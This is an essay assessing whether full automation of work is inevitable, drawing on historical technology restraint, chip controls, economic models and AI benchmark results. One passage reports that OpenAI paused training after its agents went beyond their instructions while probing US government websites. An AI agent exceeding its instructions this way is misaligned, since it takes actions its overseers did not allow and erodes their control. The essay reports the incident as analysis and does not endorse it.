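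The founders could reply that many states that abstained had a substitute, a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them. This is true of South Korea and Taiwan, which also gave up their programmes under American pressure. But diplomats created that substitute, just as subsidies created cheap solar power. Inspectors also helped, because a state needs large, distinctive plants to make the material for a bomb. The fall in stockpiles is weaker evidence than the small number of nuclear states, because the United States and Russia kept enough warheads to destroy each other, so neither gave up the advantage the weapons provide.

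The ban on biological weapons shows how a country can secretly break a treaty when nobody can check compliance. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, partly because his officials thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and stockpiling, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

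This story fits the founders' rule quite well. The United States gave up a weapon for which it had a substitute, and its rival cheated because it saw an advantage and ran little risk of being caught. The convention probably still did some good. Maas lists several biological weapons programmes that states slowed or that never became very effective, and no state today openly claims a right to such weapons.

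Full automation is easier to restrain than a weapon in one respect. A single country with a bomb changes the security of all the others, but an AI system that could do every job does not fully automate an economy until employers use it everywhere. A country that failed to stop the invention of such a system could therefore still limit its use. Whether it could sustain those limits depends on how far it would fall behind countries without them.

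### Valuable technologies held back in peacetime

#### Cloning and edited embryos

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have made one. The founders fairly reply that the benefits of human cloning would come too slowly for this to be strong evidence that societies can hold back powerful technologies. A government that wanted to clone a generation of gifted scientists would have to wait at least twenty years for the first of them, and it could get many of the same benefits by educating the children it already has.

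The same reply applies to most of the restraint on heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue such technologies, even though they never agreed to hold back and the technologies would make them more competitive. The taboo has not been absolute, since by 2025 American start-ups had raised money to research embryo editing. But scientists could have done much more in this field, and stigma within the profession has held most of them back.

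Grace, who founded AI Impacts, lists other technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including fracking, genetically modified food and some vaccines. American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. She also mentions unintended delays. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

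#### Who would have gained

Her cases are strong evidence that large benefits to society don't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. They are weaker evidence against the founders' argument, which is about advantages to the adopter. A strep A vaccine would have benefited patients, many of them poor, while the officials who decided on trials would have received little credit for lives saved and much blame for deaths.

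AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by over a month, which would have prevented many thousands of deaths and been worth at least billions of dollars. But researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether a vaccine maker could have captured much of that value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

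Geoengineering is the hardest case for the founders. Aircraft could spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and the cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The cooling would come within months or years, faster than cutting emissions could achieve it. Yet no government has done it. Climate scientists and campaign groups have blocked even small experiments, and opponents cite the lack of research as a reason not to proceed.

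The spread of benefits across the world only partly explains why no country has acted. Even on the least favourable figures, a benefit of $1 trillion and a cost of $10 billion, a country that received a tenth of the benefit would gain ten times what it spent. Several countries are large enough to receive that share. Their governments may fear that neighbours would blame them for every drought, or they may be waiting until warming does more damage, in which case they will hold back only until the temptation grows. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, but finds the lack of research more puzzling.

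### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough judgements, and "advantage" means the advantage to whoever would have adopted the technology.

| Technology | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Ease of detection | How long the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Moderate, slow | Good | Easy | Since a referendum in 1987 |
| Nuclear weapons outside the nine states | Very large, quick | An ally's protection, for some | Fairly easy | Since 1945 for most states |
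| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Good for nuclear powers | Hard | Since 1975, with large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Printing in Ottoman Turkish | Large, slow | Scribes | Easy | About 270 years |
| British textile machinery abroad | Large, fairly quick | Poor | Hard | About 20 years |
| Chinese silk-making in the West | Large, commercial | Poor | Hard | More than 600 years |
| Strong encryption abroad | Large, quick | Poor | Very hard | Under 10 years, and only in part |
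| Human cloning | Small, very slow | Good | Fairly hard | Since the 1990s |
| Heritable genome editing | Uncertain, very slow | Embryo screening, in part | Hard | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Geoengineering | Very large, fairly quick | Poor at that speed | Easy | Since the 1970s |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Large for society, quick | Ordinary trials | Easy | About a year |

The founders' rule fits these cases quite well. Restraint lasted when the advantage came slowly or there was a good substitute, but usually broke down within a generation when the advantage came quickly, substitutes were poor and detection was hard. Silk is the exception, though the Silk Road era had no printed manuals or internet to spread the technique.

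But ease of detection seems to matter about as much as substitutes do, and the founders leave it out. Restraint has lasted for nuclear weapons and geoengineering, the two cases that combine a very large advantage with reasonably easy detection. Two cases cannot establish a law, and researchers picked most of the cases in the table because they were striking. Still, they suggest that predictions about whether a technology can be restrained should consider how hard it would be to hide.

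The rule also depends on how much rivalry a society faces. keller observes that the Amish still exist despite all the incentives of the modern world, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years even though water runs downhill. The Amish can farm with horses because the United States defends them and no neighbour will conquer them for being inefficient, but nation states rarely have such a protector.

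### Could any case refute the rule?

Drago's most serious charge against the founders is that no evidence could count against their claim. They can say that any technology that spreads offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology a society forgoes either lacked one or hasn't had enough time to spread. He also points out that they begin the essay by saying technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later defend this only for technologies with overwhelming advantages.

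The charge is partly fair. The founders' rule depends on how large the advantage is, how soon it comes and what the substitutes cost, all of which can be observed, so the rule could be proved wrong. But they never say how large or how soon, and they apply the rule to cases whose outcome they already know. For example, they explain that human cloning did not spread because its benefits would have come too slowly. That judgement would be more convincing if they had made it in 1997, before the outcome was known.

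Maas explains that hindsight misleads people because failed arms control leaves visible weapons, while a cancelled project leaves little or no record. Historians who find a cancelled project may assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to finish it. Maas grants that in some cases officials apparently stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In a few others, though, they seem to have stopped because of risk, treaties or public pressure. His examples of abandoned plans include a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It is hard to see what a state could have done with Teller's bomb that it could not do with its others, so not every example counts against the founders.

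An independent measure of decisive advantage would have to be defined before anyone knew the outcome. It would use two quantities, the adopter's yearly gain compared with the best substitute, as a share of its national income, and the delay in years before that gain arrives. The gain would include only what the adopter itself would keep after subtracting penalties, retaliation and the risk of harming itself. The rule would then predict that restraint fails whenever the gain is above one fixed level and the delay is below another. Researchers would choose both levels in advance, ask people who did not know the outcomes to estimate the gain and delay from documents of the time, and include technologies that nobody ever built. Weapons would need a different scale, such as the chance of winning a war.

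Nobody seems to have done such a study. Geoengineering and the abandoned nuclear programmes would be good places to look for exceptions. The results would depend heavily on whether the study subtracted the risk to the adopter from a technology's value. Grace argues that if a kind of AI would probably destroy those who built it, it is worth nothing to them, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to make it. People could still build it by mistake, or because they disagreed about the danger.

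The measure would also be hard to apply to AI, because experts disagree about *B*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals that fear its lead in AI, considers whether powerful AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate all others. It cites an analysis by Coates, who thinks technical conditions make this unlikely. The founders argue from economic growth instead, and expect any country that rejects AI to fall behind quickly. If they are right about growth, full automation would score higher on *B* than almost anything in the table, and the historical cases of restraint would be a poor guide to whether societies could hold it back.

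### What AI's own record shows

AI has been held back before, though not because people feared it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest, as a plausible case that it has not investigated. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas adds that early investment in a rival approach to AI, and in hardware that suited it, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Because neural networks are the basis of today's AI, delays this long matter to the argument.

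But funders gave up because AI was not yet making money. Maas himself thinks restraint is harder now. States and companies have most easily abandoned technologies that were many years from being useful, earned nothing in the meantime, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. AI already earns a great deal of money, and many companies in several countries develop it.

#### The pauses of 2026

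OpenAI has stopped some of its own training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

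In late September OpenAI said it had again paused training of its latest models. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

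A government has also forced a company to withdraw models that customers were already using. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review of the national security risks (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

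These events show that a leading AI company can be stopped, at least briefly. OpenAI made real sacrifices without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and one order from a government department took two of the most powerful models off the market. But the founders never denied that delay is possible, and every stop except the hold on OpenAI's largest run lasted less than three weeks. A competitor can gain little in that time, so the incentive to defect is weak. The June order also restricted only the use of finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. OpenAI paused so that it could continue more safely, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Evidence about lasting restraint would have to come from a company or country that held back for years while its rivals moved ahead, or from rivals that agreed to hold back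 together.

### Chips as a point of control

Lasting restraint would require some way to detect violations, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why tracking chips is the best candidate for AI. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Mechanize founder of the same surname.) Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make virtually all the best ones, and those factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is also concentrated in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors would therefore know where to look for a big training run, much as nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants.

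Governments already control access to advanced chips. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2018. ECFR's *The power of control* describes a later agreement among three states that also covered the tools for making chips. These states want to stay ahead of a rival, as Britain did with its old laws on machinery, rather than give up the technology. But the same factories and data centres would be the natural place to enforce a limit that applied to everyone.

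Chips will become less useful for controlling AI as training requires fewer of them. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a developer could train an equally able model in the same time with about 400 chips after five years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, 28 chips would be enough after two years, and inspectors could not find every group of that size.

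Governments would therefore have to keep tightening any limit on chips, or also restrict research into better methods. Research restrictions are hard to enforce because people can carry ideas in their heads, as Slater did with the design of a spinning machine. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps on computing power would slow this research dramatically, and suggested combining them with legal measures. Once a dangerous model exists, it is even harder to control, because a few chips can run it and its files, like encryption software, fit on an ordinary disk.

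Peter Barnett is concerned with catastrophe, which a single hidden model could cause. Full automation would be harder to hide, because employers would have to run AI and robots in every industry and the workers they replaced would notice. A government that could no longer find small training runs could still license how companies use the resulting models, as it licenses medicines and power stations. It could enforce such rules within its borders for a long time if it were willing to compete at a disadvantage with countries that had none.

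## Must full automation beat AI that assists workers?

According to step 3 of the argument, full automation beats AI that assists workers by so much that a country which kept people in their jobs would fall far behind its rivals. The founders have a good reason to believe this about the work that economic growth depends on, but growth may not depend on all work. Their critics have good evidence that governments can redirect invention. They have much less evidence that workers with AI tools could compete with machines indefinitely.

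### One person in every room

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. In the first, a cleaner gets better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. In the second, a humanoid robot cleans the whole room alone. The first way needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no cleaners. This is the bottleneck argument that if one step of a job still needs a person, that step limits the output however fast the other steps become.

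Suppose a person must still do the part of each job that used to take a share *s* of the time, and a machine does the rest *k* times as fast as a person did. Output per person then rises by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even with an infinitely fast machine, the factor cannot exceed 1/s.

| Share a person must still do (*s*) | Gain if the machine is 10 times as fast | Gain if it is 100 times as fast | Highest possible gain |
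|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that the person waits while the machine works. Someone who starts the next job in the meantime can reach the highest gain sooner, but cannot exceed it.

Leaving 10% of every job to people would cap the gain from automation at tenfold, which is still enormous. At 2% growth a year, an economy takes about 116 years to grow tenfold, so the cap might not matter for a century. It would matter much sooner if AI made growth much faster. On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu and Erdil defended the possibility of 30% growth a year, at which rate an economy grows tenfold in about nine years.

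Erdil and Besiroglu had set out the economics in an earlier paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). It observed that an economy can use its profits to build more machines but not more people. If machines can do people's work, the workforce can therefore grow as fast as investment allows. A larger workforce produces more, which pays for still more machines. But the paper also weighed nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and concluded that high confidence in explosive growth "seems currently unwarranted", a much less certain position than that of the 2025 essay.

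Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and used to take an hour to clean a room. With good machines, the cleaner needs only six minutes, which costs $2 in wages. Removing the cleaner then saves money only if a machine can do those last six minutes of work for less than $2, and the tasks still left to people are usually the hardest to automate. The founders skip this cost comparison by assuming a robot that can already clean the whole room.

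They also leave out arrangements between the two. One person might watch a hundred robots from an office and visit only the rooms where a robot gets stuck. This is still augmentation, because a worker keeps a job, but it allows nearly as many clean rooms as full automation would. The other ninety-nine cleaners, though, could all keep their jobs only if people wanted a hundred times as many clean rooms.

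### The work that growth depends on

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo turns the bottleneck argument into a formal model. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He then asks which work the economy would hand over to AI.

In the model, people and computers can both do any kind of work. The amount done of each kind is L + Q/α, where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. He suggests that producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science might be bottlenecks. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep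 growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed. He suggests this might include hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and academic economics.

His main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, even though the principle of comparative advantage might suggest that people would keep the work in which computers have the smallest lead. By that principle, two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. To see why people might not keep that work, suppose that computers cook meals and people deliver them. As computing power keeps doubling, cooked meals pile up while the number of deliveries stays the same. The economy then gains more by moving some of the computers to deliveries than by cooking more meals, even if computers are worse at delivering than at cooking.

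Once computers do every kind of bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. People may still work alongside them, but growth no longer depends on their work. This strongly supports step 3 if both of Restrepo's assumptions hold. However, the first assumption is that machines can do every job, so the model shows how far an economy would use that ability, not whether anyone will create it.

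Restrepo also does not find that people must leave every job. They may keep supplementary work because enough people can already do it cheaply, so the computing power is worth more elsewhere. He considers it possible that much of today's work will never be automated.

In a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025, *Discussion*) point out that unlimited growth doesn't require AI to be able to do everything, only some set of tasks that can expand output by themselves. This weakens the founders' case, because a country could leave some jobs to people and still grow as fast as its rivals in the long run.

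Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will become abundant so easily. According to figures they reproduce, the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. A person may also be cheaper than a machine that can already do the same task. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of work that computer vision could take over, which estimated that employing people would stay worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

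### Work that people want from people

Some customers pay specifically for work done by a person. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but people still watch human champions. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about sport, where the athletes' struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. They think it is hard even to say what the AI equivalent of an athlete's work would be.

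Restrepo expects that enough computing power could overcome most preferences of this kind. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, has perfect knowledge of the patient, never tires and is available at any hour. He thinks few people would insist on a human instead, and even fewer would choose a human doctor for a sick child if an AI doctor were better. This is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, religious ministry or a friend's wedding speech, where people care who is competing or speaking.

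Laws can also keep people in a job after machines have become cheaper and better at it, by requiring that a person do the work. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy, so Restrepo's imaginary therapist could not legally practise there. American rules require at least two pilots on large airliners, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

Whether such laws could last depends on the job. If a country reserves therapy for people, it pays more for therapy, but its economy keeps growing. If it requires people to run its power stations or laboratories, it may hold back everything that depends on electricity or research, and the founders' warning about falling behind becomes much more serious. Competition would therefore put strong pressure on some restrictions and very little on others. The founders' prediction that machines will take over "virtually all human jobs"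 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Changing what inventors work on

Differential technological development means speeding up protective or helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and it does not require anyone to stop a technology permanently. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason why attack tools must come before defensive ones. The helpful technology may also be a substitute for the harmful one, as solar power is for coal. Drago hopes that AI that helps people do their work can substitute for AI that replaces them.

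The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for this kind of steering in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that engineers, executives and governments have too much incentive to pursue AI that imitates people and too little to pursue AI that extends what people can do. He asked readers to imagine that inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics, and hardly any work, but no modern medicine or air travel. Most progress since then has come from new things rather than cheaper production of old ones.

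His example exposes a weakness in the founders' story about the cleaner, in which the job is fixed and the question is who can do it with less labour. But the example doesn't show that people will be needed for the new things. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) observes that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI with general abilities might do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

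#### Taxes on workers and machines

The tax system is one of the incentives Brynjolfsson complained of. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that American taxes took 25.5 to 33.5% of the return to labour. The rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A firm could therefore gain by replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive. They calculated that the best set of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

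This is good evidence that some automation results from policy. It is compatible with Restrepo's later prediction that machines would take over all bottleneck work. A tax can determine whether a firm uses a worker or a machine when their costs are close, but it matters little when the machine's cost is falling fast. If the cost of automating a task halved every year, a new 30% tax on the machine would delay automation by less than five months. Taxes could matter more through their effect on research, since firms look for profitable inventions.

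#### Cleaner cars and cheaper solar panels

The car industry provides some of the best evidence that prices change what firms invent. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues (2016) followed patents across 80 countries over several decades. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents for ordinary engines as dirty. They used the countries where each firm filed its patents to work out which fuel prices mattered to it, so they could compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year.

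When the fuel price was 10% higher, firms filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep inventing whatever they had invented before, so an early push could have lasting effects. In a simulation where fuel prices rose 40%, the stock of clean inventions overtook the stock of dirty ones after fifteen years. The study is strong evidence against the founders' claim that choices leave the order of technologies roughly unchanged, at least for technologies that compete with each other. But patents are only a first step, and the study did not test whether customers would buy clean cars.

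Solar power did later win customers. Roser (2020) reports in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* that the price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Each doubling of total installed capacity cut the price by about 20%. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, and nuclear power also followed one until about 1970.

A falling price does not show what caused the fall. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) calculates how much factors such as panel efficiency, silicon use and factory size contributed to a 97% fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. It attributes about 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market, which encouraged private research and larger factories. The estimate assumes that firms would not have built that market without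 the policies, which is plausible because few customers would have bought solar power at its early prices.

### Could workers with AI tools keep up?

Drago wants augmentation to repeat the success of solar power, and he gives three reasons to think it can. First, few people can improve the best AI systems, so their choices affect what gets built. He notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly raised the offer by half when the researcher refused. Second, people whose jobs are under threat will pay for tools that keep them employable, a demand he calls a countermarket. Third, augmentation has more potential customers than automation because there are far more workers than employers. Companies that make augmentation tools could learn from more users and improve their products faster.

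The shortage of talent shows that a few people can influence the speed of the work. It is weaker evidence that they can change its direction, because the companies that can pay a billion dollars mostly want them to build more capable general systems. The shortage would also ease if AI took over more of AI research.

Drago acknowledges the main weakness of the countermarket. Workers can buy tools only while they have money, so demand could collapse if enough of them lost their jobs. He compares this to nuclear power, which was once practical but is now too expensive compared with its rivals. He therefore wants people to invest in augmentation now.

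The learning curve is the hardest of the three to apply to AI. Solar panels and coal power stations share few parts, so better panels didn't make coal cheaper. But AI tools and agents often run on the same models, so improving a model for one use usually improves it for the other. A tool may even record how its user does the job, which would help train an agent to do it.

The cost of a solar panel could also fall by more than 99% because manufacturers could make or use every ingredient more cheaply, whereas augmentation always includes some paid human time. If the cleaner's six minutes cost $2 and the machine's part of the job costs $3, the cleaner accounts for 40% of the bill. If the machine's part falls to 30 cents, the cleaner accounts for 87%. As machines get cheaper, a firm could save a larger share of the remaining cost by doing without the person. Subsidies can make augmentation better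 and delay this, but they can't remove the cost of the person's time.

Drago's answer is partly to change what people contribute. His company is working on AI systems that each serve one person and learn from that person's private knowledge, tastes and values. He would also build superhuman tools for narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and spread AI among many owners. Those owners might keep an income even if their labour added little, which would address some of the worry about full automation without preventing it. Drago admits that both his vision and the founders' are extremely speculative. He adds that Mechanize is itself practising differential technological development, since it hopes to speed up automation before competing tools are ready.

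### How much work AI can do now

The bottleneck argument compares a worker's tools with a machine that needs no help, and such machines are still rare. The Remote Labor Index tests for them by giving AI agents whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 240 projects, ranging from architecture and product design to video and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compared its result with the professional's. The agent succeeded if most of the evaluators decided that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

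In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing or incomplete parts in 36%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. Part of the improvement came from a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The testers also allowed the model up to $150 per project, although people had done half the projects for $200 or less. The June export order interrupted the test after 218 projects, but the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

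In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best result thirteen months earlier. Any forecast based on the 2025 result is therefore obsolete.

A rough calculation shows how such a score would affect output per person. The 2025 evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project. Suppose a client spends that long checking every AI result and pays a person to start again on the 58.7% that fail. People would then spend about 60% as long on a typical project as before, so each could complete about 1.7 times as many. If the AI never failed and people only had to check its work, each could complete about sixty times as many. Real clients might need longer to check, because the evaluators could compare each result with a professional's finished version. Handing the checking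 to AI does not yet solve the problem, since 新智元 reported that AI judges had overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold.

The index also excludes physical labour, teamwork, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results took time to appear. Mazeika and colleagues caution that an AI could succeed on every project in the index and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Freelance projects come with a clear brief, whereas many employees spend part of their day finding out what needs doing.

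AI looks less capable in tests closer to an ordinary job. Epoch AI, the founders' former employer, tried to automate some of its own work, including graphic design and planning research. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the best two met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong and colleagues think ordinary benchmarks overstate AI's readiness for jobs, partly because those benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Hong found that the newest models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

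Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reached a similar view after using the same model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps that are now harder to describe than simple errors. He noted that this standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. In terms of the bottleneck argument, *s* is falling quickly for computer work but remains large for most jobs as a whole.

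### When full automation might arrive

Many forecasters now expect AI to match remote workers well before 2040 to 2045, the dates Besiroglu and Erdil gave in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

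These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and people answer differently when asked about jobs. In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey is too old to rely on for the dates themselves, but the 69-year gap is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of full automation.

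The date of full automation matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to steer AI toward assisting workers. Solar power took more than forty years to become cheap, and in the simulation clean-car inventions took fifteen years to overtake dirty ones. If the forecast the founders made in 2025 was right, subsidies for augmentation that began now would have a similar amount of time to work. If AI can do nearly every task by 2028, the subsidies will have hardly begun to take effect, and laws about where employers may use AI would be a quicker way to keep people in their jobs.

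## If one company abstains, will others do the same work?

Step 4 of the argument is that anyone's choice affects only when full automation comes. Barnett and colleagues assume that others will do the work if they abstain, which is probably true of most of what Mechanize does. But replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if a given person or company did not, reduces the good a company does as much as the harm. It therefore cannot show that hastening automation is worthwhile.

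### The idle argument

The Stoics, a school of ancient Greek and Roman philosophers, believed that fate determines everything that happens. Their opponents answered with the idle argument. If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Anyone who reasoned like this about everything would never do anything.

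Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. In an example Cicero reports in *On Fate*, even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he will not have him without sleeping with a woman. In the same way, a patient may be fated to call a doctor and to recover because of it.

This reply applies to full automation too. If full automation is inevitable, it is because thousands of engineers, investors and officials will keep working towards it, and it would not come if they all stopped. Someone can therefore be sure that it will come and still think the work matters.

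Drago overlooks this when he accuses the founders of inconsistency. He writes that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, and he compares the founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. Marx could have answered, like Chrysippus, that the revolution was certain partly because people like him would agitate for it. The founders can also say they want full automation to come sooner.

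The Stoic scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that if everything is fated, the call to the doctor was fated too, so it is unclear how the patient acted freely. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the idle argument as a real difficulty for the Stoics. The founders can't use these problems about free will to excuse their own choices, because their essay asks engineers to choose to join them.

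The founders' argument that other companies would do the same work is better than the idle argument. A patient who doesn't call a doctor probably won't see one, but an AI lab that can't buy RL environments from Mechanize can buy them from another company. So one company's work might make almost no difference, even though full automation depends on the work of the whole industry.

### "Somebody else would have"

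Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

A company that excuses its work by saying others would do it anyway confuses how much difference the work makes with whether the company is responsible for the result. A getaway driver may make no difference to a robbery if the gang had another driver ready, but a court will still convict him. Philosophers have mostly discussed this excuse in connection with jobs, where both questions come up at once.

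#### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this argument in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who will pursue the work much more keenly.

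Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would have to tell George to take the job. He considered this a fault in utilitarianism. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George cannot treat his deepest commitments as one more item to weigh against what other people will do.

Even someone who disagrees with Williams cannot use the older chemist's reasoning to defend Mechanize. George would do good by working more slowly than his rival and delaying the weapons, whereas Mechanize's founders want the work to go faster than it would without them.

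#### Harm through the job, good through the salary

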